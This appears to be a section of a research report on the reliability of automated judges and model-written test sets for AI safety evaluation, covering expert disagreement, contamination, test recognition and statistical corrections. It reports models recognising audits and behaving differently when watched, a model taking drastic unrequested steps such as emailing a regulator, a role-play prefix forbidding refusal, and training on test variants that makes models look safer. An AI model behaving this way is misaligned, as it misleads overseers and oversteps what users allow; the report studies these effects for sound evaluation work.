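OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests models on health conversations, also gives its judge specific criteria. GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets each criterion. To check its grading, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on *macro-F1*. This measure averages a grader's F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well just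 by choosing the more common label. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that standard isn't high, since the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 65% of cases. That puts their kappa with each other at only about 0.36.

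The result also applies only to GPT-4.1. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded the same HealthBench answers, and their verdicts varied. A developer that switches to a newer grader would have to repeat the validation.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two groups totaling 135 physicians on the same 82,500 decisions about whether answers met specific criteria. Agreement between the physicians was substantial but uneven. The benchmark's automated judge achieved an average macro-F1 of 0.826 against them, which shows that close agreement with physicians is possible on a large sample. This is higher than GPT-4.1's figure on HealthBench, but the criteria and answers differ, so it doesn't show that the ClinConsensus judge is better.

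These medical results are the strongest evidence that a judge can stand in for a specialist on some tasks. None of the studies tests a judge on dangerous biology or chemistry, where a single missed answer could do far more harm.

### Chinese safety rules

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety judges on C-SafeQA, a set of 37,660 Chinese-language answers from four models. The benchmark's rules come from an internal safety policy with 269 specific risks, not from the national standard GB/T 45654. Its questions include 538 plain prompts and 8,877 altered versions that disguise the request or pressure the model to comply.

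YuFeng-XGuard caught the largest share of unsafe answers to the altered prompts, 64%, and flagged 12% of the safe ones. WildGuard flagged only 3% of the safe answers but caught just 23% of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the safe answers. None of the seven judges caught more than 27% of the unsafe answers to prompts with a message hidden in the structure of the text.

Errors of this size can decide whether a model passes. According to the reference labels, Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 30% of the altered prompts. With WildGuard's average error rates, the measured rate would be

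$$0.30 \times 0.23 + 0.70 \times 0.03 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. That would satisfy a 10% limit like the one in China's national standard, though the standard's separate human check would probably catch the problem.

However, language models produced most of C-SafeQA's reference labels. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 labelled each answer. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the label, and human experts inspected a random 20% of these cases. When only two agreed, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the answer, and experts inspected 40% of cases. When all three differed, Opus also reviewed the answer, and experts inspected 80%. Three experts first labelled the inspected cases independently, and their final decision replaced the models' label.

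This method sensibly puts human effort where the models disagree, but it leaves 80% of the unanimous labels without a human check. If all three models made the same mistake, it would usually go uncorrected, and a judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong. The results therefore show how far seven specialised judges fall short of a panel of larger models whose labels experts partly checked. They are much weaker evidence of how those larger models would compare with experts.

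Some of the disagreements are also about policy. The benchmark's rules count a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful. One model translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The reference label was "unsafe", while YuFeng-XGuard labeled it "safe". Someone who thinks a translator isn't responsible for the content would agree with YuFeng-XGuard's label.

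The studies differ too much to rank the judges, but the people who supplied the labels and the direction of the errors are worth comparing:

| Study | Who supplied the labels | Agreement between people | Judge's result | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis study | Two raters without clinical training | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75 | Kappa can't show direction |
| *IndicSafe* | 18 bilingual annotators | Kappa 0.67 | Kappa 0.64 | Missed harms |
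| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Researchers and hired annotators | 95% in a check of 90 assignments | Often close to chance on flagged answers | False alarms; total misses unknown |
| Szymanski and colleagues | 20 dietitians and psychologists | 72% to 75% | 60% to 64% | Overlooked harmful advice |
| HealthBench analysis | 186 physicians | Macro-F1 0.57 to 0.73 | Macro-F1 0.709 | Macro-F1 can't show direction |
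| C-SafeQA | Language models, partly checked by three experts | Not comparable | Sensitivity 23% to 64% | Mostly missed harms |

### When experts disagree with one another

When experts disagree among themselves, no automated judge can agree with all of them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75% of diagnoses overall but only 48% of borderline ones. Whether this excuses a judge's errors depends on why the experts disagree, though it seems unfair to fault a judge just for disagreeing with them.

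Human annotators and automated judges sometimes disagree because the rubric is unclear. *IndicSafe* defines "safe" to include appropriate refusals but also has a separate "refusal" label, so an annotator and a judge could label the same polite refusal differently even if they agree that it was harmless. Better definitions would remove this kind of disagreement.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two generations of the same model family rated the seriousness of 171 omissions in clinical notes without a rubric. They agreed on 66%, but their kappa was only 0.18. Most of the disagreement went one way because the models applied different standards for "critical". Of the 52 omissions that one model rated "supporting", the other rated 37 critical. With a rubric, the share of omissions that one family's model rated critical rose from 51% to 64%. When two clinicians checked the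 rubric on different cases, 25 of 32 grades matched exactly and the rest were one grade apart.

Missing information can also cause disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some HealthBench conversations according to whether key facts were missing or the medicine was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing facts or ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which only the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a good answer to an uncertain question admits the uncertainty, but fill in missing facts in different ways. Test writers could reduce this disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age or current medication.

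Clearer questions would not remove most of the disagreement, though. The tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and medical specialty and the wording of the criteria didn't explain much either. Some of the rest may be reasoned differences of opinion, and some may be inconsistency in how each physician grades. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. When pathologists in another study reread the same borderline biopsies, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

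With modest effort, an evaluator can investigate why experts disagree. If they agree after someone rewrites the rubric or adds missing facts, the problem was in the test. If the same expert changes their mind on a second reading, more labels per answer will help. If well-informed experts keep giving opposite answers for reasons they can explain, the ambiguity is real, and a single correct label would be misleading. The psychosis researchers did some of this in advance by trying their criteria on three spare cases and rewriting the criteria on which raters disagreed.

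Replacing experts with an automated judge can distort the result even if the judge agrees with them as often as they agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas found little consistent difference in strictness between physicians. Their figures imply that a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts differs from the average by about 6.6 percentage points. If ten physicians share the grading, these differences largely cancel out, and the typical error falls to about two points. If a single automated judge is 6.6 points too lenient, having it grade more answers does not reduce that error.

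Bedi and colleagues found that a panel of language models agreed with clinicians more (0.47) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.43), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas think the models were probably more consistent, not better at medicine.

Combining the experts' labels creates another problem. Researchers often reduce several labels to one by majority vote and then compare the judge with the result. Suppose each of three experts independently has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle danger. The chance that at least one notices it is

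$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

but the chance that a majority does is only

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

More than half of the dangers that somebody noticed would be labeled "safe". A judge that missed all of them would be counted as agreeing with the experts, and its kappa could also be very high if such dangers are rare.

Discussion works better than a vote here, because the expert who noticed the danger can explain it to the others. The psychosis researchers and the experts who checked C-SafeQA both settled disagreements this way. Developers could also keep every expert's label and report how often the judge caught answers that at least one expert had flagged. Some of those flags would be mistakes, but the figure would show whether the judge regularly misses dangers that only one expert notices.

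## Test sets written by language models

Even if experts grade every answer correctly, a test can give misleading results because its questions repeat one another, resemble the model's training data, or look so artificial that the model behaves differently than it would with a real user. People write bad questions too, but a language model can write thousands of them in an afternoon. Studies of synthetic test sets can help show whether replacing human-written questions with model-written ones makes tests less valid, but they provide little evidence about whether mandates cause developers to make that switch.

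### How a synthetic test set is made

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of test questions about behaviours such as telling users what they want to hear. Crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the models' labels for the questions. This was good evidence that models could write clear questions on a chosen subject, but weaker evidence that the questions were the ones an expert would ask.

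A team that builds a synthetic safety test today might go through six steps:

1. List the risks and divide each into narrower topics.
2. Collect seed examples that show what a good question looks like.
3. Have a language model write new questions from the seeds, often by varying the speaker, tone or language.
4. Filter out questions that are harmless, badly worded or too easy.
5. Remove near-duplicates. A program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops questions whose numbers are too similar.
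6. Have people review some or all of the remaining questions.

In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) automated every step of building a test set and left out human review. They began with two million harmful prompts, of which 48% came from existing benchmarks, 31% from language models and the rest from websites. Software agents sorted the prompts into 265 narrow topics and wrote more where a topic had too few. They also rephrased prompts in the voices of characters such as an angry gambler, and translated them into eight languages. After filtering, 23,446 prompts remained. The process took 94 hours, whereas comparable benchmarks typically took over a month.

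People still made some of the important choices. When the agent that filtered out duplicates chose its own similarity threshold, it usually picked 0.9, which let too many repeats through, so the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.75.

SafetyFlow's filter kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of a random set of models. The filter helps to tell models apart, as the gap between the safest and least safe models was 33 percentage points in the finished benchmark and 13 without it. But because the prompts were chosen for making models fail, a model's unsafe rate on them is a poor guide to its unsafe rate in everyday use. A model used in the filtering would also tend to look worse than an equally safe one that wasn't.

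Leaving out human review is risky even when the instructions are good. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. They rewrote their instructions several times and added automatic filters. All 16 generated DROP questions in one sample then met the original guidelines, but only 89% did in a sample of 100. For CondaQA, 73% of the generated questions met the guidelines.

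### Low diversity

China's standard requires a question bank to include at least 50 questions about gender discrimination. Suppose a developer thinks of five requests, from an employer who wants to reject a pregnant applicant, a manager who wants to pay a woman less than a man, a bank clerk who wants to refuse a woman a loan, a teacher who wants to keep girls out of a robotics club, and a landlord who wants to turn away single mothers. A language model then rewords each request in ten ways to produce the 50 questions.

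Suppose also that the model being tested would help with 20% of all the situations that could come up under this heading, and that its response doesn't depend on how a situation is worded. A bank built from five randomly chosen situations then has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of including none that the model would help with. For a bank of 50 different situations, the chance is about 1 in 70,000, yet both banks count as 50 questions toward the quota.

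In practice, a model may refuse one wording and accept another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same situation, the 50 questions are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent ones. That is five if $\rho$ is 1, and about nine if $\rho$ is 0.5. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about cost: when two test items are nearly identical, keeping both doubles the expense and adds little information.

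*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's refusals could change when a request was phrased differently, so ten wordings of the same situation can still show whether the model is consistent. A developer could report how many of the five situations produced at least one unsafe answer. Reporting the result as if it came from 50 separate situations would be misleading.

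Removing near-duplicates helps a benchmark separate safer models from less safe ones, as SafetyFlow shows. Without that step, its benchmark would have had 46,534 prompts, almost twice as many, but a gap of only 28 points between the safest and least safe models. However, a similarity filter can miss prompts that describe the same situation in different words. Zhu and colleagues also skipped a check for similar sentence structures because it would have taken too long.

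Existing benchmarks are repetitive too. Zhu and colleagues classed about 30% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks as redundant, and 40% in a fourth. Asking a model for variety doesn't solve the problem, at least in languages it knows poorly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models for texts on different topics and in different styles. In Bemba and Aymara, which have little written material online, all three used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. At least ten four-word sequences were repeats in 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude Opus 4's.

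### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

Xu and colleagues also measured whether a model does better on a test it wrote. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated every text into English. In one version, the model that had written the texts also graded the translations, and each model ranked itself first in the average over four languages.

To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, the researchers replaced the grader with an independent program for scoring translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When each model also did the grading, its advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Self-preference in grading therefore adds to a bias already present in the test texts.

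Lack of variety seems to partly explain the advantage. Each model's texts were more similar to one another, even on unrelated topics, than to another model's texts. The advantage was smaller for all three models with the 50 most varied texts out of 200 than with the 50 least varied, and for Claude it disappeared.

The advantage also depends on the language. On chat prompts in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others did. In Bemba, it was 0.39 places for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. This is a problem for mandates that cover many languages, because developers have most reason to generate questions in languages with few human-written tests, where the bias is likely to be largest.

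*Silencer* (2025), which studied the same kind of bias, found that some models did worse than expected on tests written by language models. The bias matters less when the models differ greatly in quality. Xu and colleagues' three models agreed, with one exception, on how to rank three weaker open models.

None of this work concerns refusals or dangerous knowledge. A model asked to write fraud requests might well choose the kinds of fraud it recognises most easily, and then refuse them all. That would lower its unsafe rate, but translation experiments can't show by how much.

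### Training on close variants

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close variants of them, so its score overstates how well it handles new cases. The usual defence is to search the training data for matching strings of text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this search can miss contamination from paraphrases, discussions of the answers and synthetic training data.

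In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such variants are and how they affect scores. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that set the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a basic programming benchmark, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. They also tried several developers' published filtering methods on these variants, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

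For the second part, they split 250 reasoning puzzles set in short stories into two equal groups. They wrote four variants of each puzzle in the first group and mixed these 500 variants into 9,500 ordinary training examples. They then trained three models on the mixture and tested the models on the second group, whose puzzles had no variants in the training data.

| Model | Accuracy after clean training | After training on exact copies of the other half | After training on variants of the other half |
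|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Training on variants raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on puzzles the models had never seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the cleanly trained model getting worse during training. Variants of each puzzle appeared at the rate found naturally in Olmo 3's data, but variants of this one benchmark made up a large share of the training examples, at 5%. In a separate experiment, training on variants of a set of logic puzzles didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

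In a safety evaluation, the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. A model trained on variants of a refusal test will look safer than it is, while one trained on variants of a virology exam will score higher and look more dangerous, which errs on the side of caution. The first error is the concern under China's standard, because the standard suggests optimising a model on a bank of safety questions. If one language model wrote both that bank and the assessment bank from the same seeds, the two would probably contain many close variants.

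#### Why new questions may not be new enough

A developer can avoid exact copies by generating fresh questions after a model has finished training. This is a real advantage over a public benchmark that has been online for years, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators keep refreshing. But shared patterns can remain if one model family is involved at every stage:

1. A developer has a model write thousands of harmful requests, with good refusals, and trains a new model on them.
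2. Some months later, the older model or a close relative writes a new safety test. None of its sentences appears in the training data, so a search for copies finds nothing.
3. The test returns to the situations and phrasing that its writer tends to produce, which the new model has learned to refuse.
4. A model from the same family grades the answers and may favour their familiar style.

Separate experiments support several of these links. Xu and colleagues found that models repeat themselves across topics, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on variants can carry over to unseen items from the same test. It is a plausible guess that the whole chain makes a model look safer. A developer could check by having people, or an unrelated model, write a small second test on the same risks. If the two tests were equally difficult, a much higher unsafe rate on the second would suggest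 that the first was too familiar to the model.

### Scenarios that look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it infers that its actions will have no consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of the large closed developers scored highest in its family.

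The test transcripts came from many established evaluations, so recognition is a problem for tests in general. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that it also affects scenarios that a language model invents as it goes along. They used Petri, an open tool for automated audits like Anthropic's, and asked each audited model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real conversation. If the two were equally convincing, the model would pick the audit about half the time. GPT-5.5 picked it 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

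The researchers then made the scenarios more realistic. At each turn, the auditor drafted several possible messages, a copy of the audited model criticised them, and the auditor rewrote them. The copy then chose the version most like real use. Win rates rose to between 6% and 26%, so even the improved audits were usually recognisable as audits.

The models' behaviour also changed, in different ways. In the original audits, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse because the request was openly harmful. In the more realistic ones, it more often went along with harm that a plausible boss had hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits, because many of its worst scores had come from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the new scenarios rarely provoked them. If the realistic audits are closer to the truth, the original ones made Sonnet 4.6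 look too good and GPT-5.5 look too bad. Recognising the tests can't be the whole explanation for the difference, because the requests also became subtler. Making the audits more realistic also made them drift away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes the link between recognizing a test and refusing as a correlation that varies from prompt to prompt. Having experts write the tests wouldn't necessarily stop models from recognizing them, either. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. A model placed in such a situation could reasonably suspect a test, however well written.

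### Synthetic and human-written tests on the same models

To find out what synthetic tests lose, Gill and colleagues gave five models both human-written and generated versions of DROP and CondaQA, using only generated questions that had passed human review. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version. On CondaQA, the differences were smaller, but the models' ranking changed, with GPT-4o last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. The samples were small, so chance may account for some of that.

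Human reviewers didn't notice the loss of difficulty. In a blind comparison, language researchers often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's questions and edits to the originals because GPT-4 Turbo's versions followed the guidelines more closely, but those versions were also simpler. Reviewers who check only whether each question is valid can therefore approve a test that is too easy. In a refusal test, easy questions are blatant requests that almost any model would turn down.

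Other comparisons are more favourable. *YourBench* (2025) recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by generating questions from Wikipedia articles. The generated questions seemed harder than the originals, but the models' average scores were in the same order on both versions. That result is based on only seven data points, and within individual subjects the correlation between scores on the two versions was 0.38. A regulator could trust the overall ranking more than a claim about a single subject, such as chemistry.

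Results also vary with the model that writes the test. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), questions written by Llama 4 Maverick produced a model ranking similar to that from human-written questions (rank correlation 0.923). On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five models in systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic and human-written tests gave substantially different rankings, some of them nearly reversed.

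These studies cover reading and factual knowledge. They suggest that a good synthetic test can often show which of two models is better, but that its scores may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. This is a serious limitation for safety rules, which tend to require a model to stay below a fixed unsafe rate, as China's 90% pass mark does. A test can rank ten models perfectly and still pass all ten when five should fail.

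### Writing questions to fit a legal list

Developers have a good reason to write new tests for the EU's Code of Practice, because the public ones barely cover some of its risks. *Bench-2-CoP* sorted questions from six benchmarks, five of which large developers commonly cite, into 22 capabilities and tendencies drawn from the Code, such as "evade human oversight." A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the sorting. The researchers had first compared it with experts on 597 questions, where their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers then matched the categories by hand to the Code's four named risks.

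| Risk in the Code | Labels counted towards it | As a share of 194,955 questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 on manipulation or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

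The 88% figure for manipulation is far too high. It is a sum of labels, and one question can have several. Most of the labels are for a tendency to make false statements, and these come largely from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a false statement. About 0.3% of all the questions are about manipulation or deception itself.

The small numbers are less certain than they look. A random sample of 597 questions would probably contain none of the 17 about weapons, so the comparison with experts is weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. Gemini could have missed some, but even if it had missed nine out of ten, there would be only 170 among nearly 195,000. The six benchmarks also leave out private and specialised tests, such as the expert-led weapons exercises in Anthropic's system card. The figures show how little public material a developer can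 reuse, and a developer with no biologists on staff may well use a language model to write the missing questions.

A legal list can also guide questions that experts write. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in six categories. They took 2,100 of the questions from a 2024 test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and don't explain how those questions were written. The other 203 draw on the knowledge of legal scholars and cover China's constitution, with 90 on facts, 90 on the meaning of its articles and 23 on realistic scenarios. The benchmark is therefore a doubtful example of a synthetic test set, although three language models graded the answers.

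The researchers compared the automated grading with three legal experts' verdicts on 249 answers. A single automated judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict 94% of the time but caught only 59% of the answers that broke the rules. The full panel of three automated judges, which had learned from experts' corrections on other cases, caught 95%. The sample seems to have included only about 22 rule-breaking answers, so the 59% and 95% figures are rough.

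Cui and colleagues also made variants of the questions simply by adding fixed text before them. In one version they told the model to play a character who rejects the rules, and in a second they also forbade it to refuse. With both instructions, the share of acceptable answers fell from 97% to 91% for Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the others. The variants added no new situations, but they revealed a weakness that had not shown up with the plain questions.

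The constitutional questions were new to this benchmark and make up only 9% of it, but they were one of the two categories in which Chinese and foreign models differed most. A developer that filled its quota by generating more questions like the original 2,100 would probably have missed much of that difference.

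## Correcting automated scores with expert labels, and rules that would require it

A developer that knows how often its automated judge errs in each direction can calculate the true unsafe rate from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for disease screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

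A judge flags the unsafe answers it catches plus the safe answers it gets wrong. If $t$ is the true unsafe rate, the reported rate $r$ is therefore

$$r = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - t)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $t$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$t = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The original judge in the earlier cost example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it reported 8.75%. The corrected rate is

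$$\frac{0.0875 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.0375}{0.75} = 0.05$$

or 5%, which is right. The lenient judge in that example reported 3.45%, and the formula turns that into 5% as well. A developer that has to correct its scores therefore gains nothing from choosing a lenient judge, as long as it measures the error rates honestly.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction works badly for inaccurate judges, whose scores most need correcting.

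### What 200 expert labels can show

Sensitivity and specificity have to come from expert labels. If experts label 200 randomly chosen answers from a model with a 5% unsafe rate, they will find about ten unsafe ones. If the judge caught eight of those ten, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the judge might miss about half of all unsafe answers or only about 6%.

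Specificity causes more of the uncertainty in the final rate, even though it is easier to measure because the sample contains about 190 safe answers. If the judge's specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Sensitivity would have to fall from 80% to 65% to have the same effect.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that allows for both. In this example, it puts the true unsafe rate between about 0.4% and 9.8%, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number of answers. The 200 expert labels alone would give a narrower interval, 2.7% to 9.0%, so the developer would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

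Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they measured seven automated judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the expert labels more efficiently. It doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It measures how far the judge's overall rate is from the experts' rate on the same answers, and subtracts the difference:

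$$\text{estimate} = r_{\text{large}} - (r_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{small}})$$

Here $r_{\text{large}}$ is the judge's unsafe rate on the large set that only the judge has labelled. The judge and the experts have both labelled the small set, where the judge's unsafe rate is $r_{\text{small}}$ and the experts' is $e_{\text{small}}$.

Suppose the judge flags 875 of 10,000 answers as unsafe, or 8.75%. Experts label another 200 answers and find ten unsafe (5%), while the judge flags 18 of the same 200 (9%). The judge's rate is four percentage points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 8.75% − 4% = 4.75%.

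Even this can be slightly less precise than the experts alone. Its typical error here is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 200 expert labels. A refined version called PPI++ fixes the problem by giving the judge only as much weight as its accuracy justifies:

$$\text{estimate} = e_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{large}} - r_{\text{small}})$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the formula doesn't use the judge's scores, and if it is 1, the result is the plain version. The best value for this judge is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 4.9% with a typical error of about 1.3 points. Reaching the same error with expert labels alone would take about 300 labels instead of 200, so at $50 a label, using the judge saves about $5,000 on one risk.

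Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also showed that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. A developer who wants larger savings therefore needs a better judge or a better way to choose which answers the experts read.

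### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. With unlimited judge labels, $n$ expert labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

expert labels without a judge. Their main theorem says that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. At best, then, the judge doubles the value of each expert label, or halves the number the developer needs.

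The theorem assumes that:

- both the experts and the judge give yes/no labels, and the experts' labels are correct
- the experts label a random sample
- the estimate is right on average
- the method uses only the labels, and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

On an exam, a model succeeds when it answers correctly, so the limit applies when the judge is no better at the exam than the model it grades. This is common with frontier models, because a new model is often better than any available judge. In a safety test, a model succeeds when its answer is safe, so the limit applies when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's unsafe rate. It applies in the example, where the judge agrees with experts on 94.3% of answers and the model is safe on 95%. If a model's unsafe rate were 1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time for the limit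 not to apply.

The theorem therefore covers many safety tests in which the judge is far more capable than the model. Dorner and colleagues were considering tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, but their proof doesn't depend on that. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model won't necessarily save many expert labels either. If it makes half as many, the maximum savings factor rises from two to four, and actual savings can be much lower. In their experiments with models from 2024, the maximum stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Both judges and the models they grade have improved since then.

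The limit matters for a mandate that covers many risks and languages, because each needs its own expert labels. In the cost example, experts cost 170 times as much as the judge for estimates of about the same accuracy. A developer can save that much only if it leaves the judge's bias uncorrected. If it has to correct the bias with randomly chosen expert labels, it can at best halve what it spends on experts.

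### Choosing which answers experts read

The theorem no longer applies if experts don't label a random sample. In the example, about 46% of the answers that the judge flags really are unsafe, compared with 1.1% of those it passes. Experts who label 100 flagged and 100 passed answers can expect to find about 46 unsafe answers in one group and one in the other. The developer then weights each group by its share of all answers:

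$$0.0875 \times 0.46 + 0.9125 \times 0.01 \approx 0.049$$

If the answers were not weighted, 47 unsafe ones out of 200 would give an estimated rate of 23.5%. The weighted estimate from these 200 labels is about as precise as one from 430 randomly chosen labels, which is slightly better than the doubling that Dorner and colleagues proved to be the maximum for random samples.

Missed harms are still hard to measure. There is a 33% chance that the 100 passed answers contain no unsafe ones, in which case the judge would seem to have missed nothing. Mixing in answers that experts have already labelled unsafe, as suggested earlier for audits, would help. If the judge catches 40 of 50 such answers, the interval for its sensitivity narrows to between 67% and 89%. But the added answers must be as hard to recognise as the unsafe ones the model produces, or the sensitivity estimate will be too high.

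Splitting expert labels evenly between flagged and passed answers is simple but not ideal. The best division, known as Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large and contain a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, nobody can calculate this division in advance, because it depends on labels the experts haven't provided yet. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) instead uses the judge's own probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 50% chance of being bad, the method treats similar answers as highly variable and sends more of them to people. How much this helps depends on the judge and the answers. If the judge is overconfident, the method would presumably send experts fewer of the answers it got wrong.

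Developers can also vary the number of labels by subject. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most when a judge predicts human ratings well in some areas and poorly in others. Safety judges seem to fit this pattern, since they agree fairly well about violence and hardly at all about risky financial or medical advice. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to individual inputs, using a policy to choose which ones go to the expensive rater. The policy's benefits also depend on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread.

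*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of a careful check on an automated judge. For each type of score, experts graded 135 answers, 15 from each of nine models, chosen to spread as evenly as possible across the judge's grades. The experts could not see the judge's grade or which model had written the answer. Such a sample contains more borderline cases than a random one, so agreement between the experts and the judge will usually be lower. A regulator that directly compared agreement on the two kinds of sample would penalise the developer that had run the harder check.

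### Reusing a correction on the next model

With a new release every month or so, developers will want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result. Whether this works depends partly on the correction method. Suppose experts checked the original judge on a model whose true unsafe rate was 20%, and the judge's rate was also 20% because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. Prediction-powered inference would then make no correction, and would give 8.75% for a next model whose true rate is 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its lower precision.

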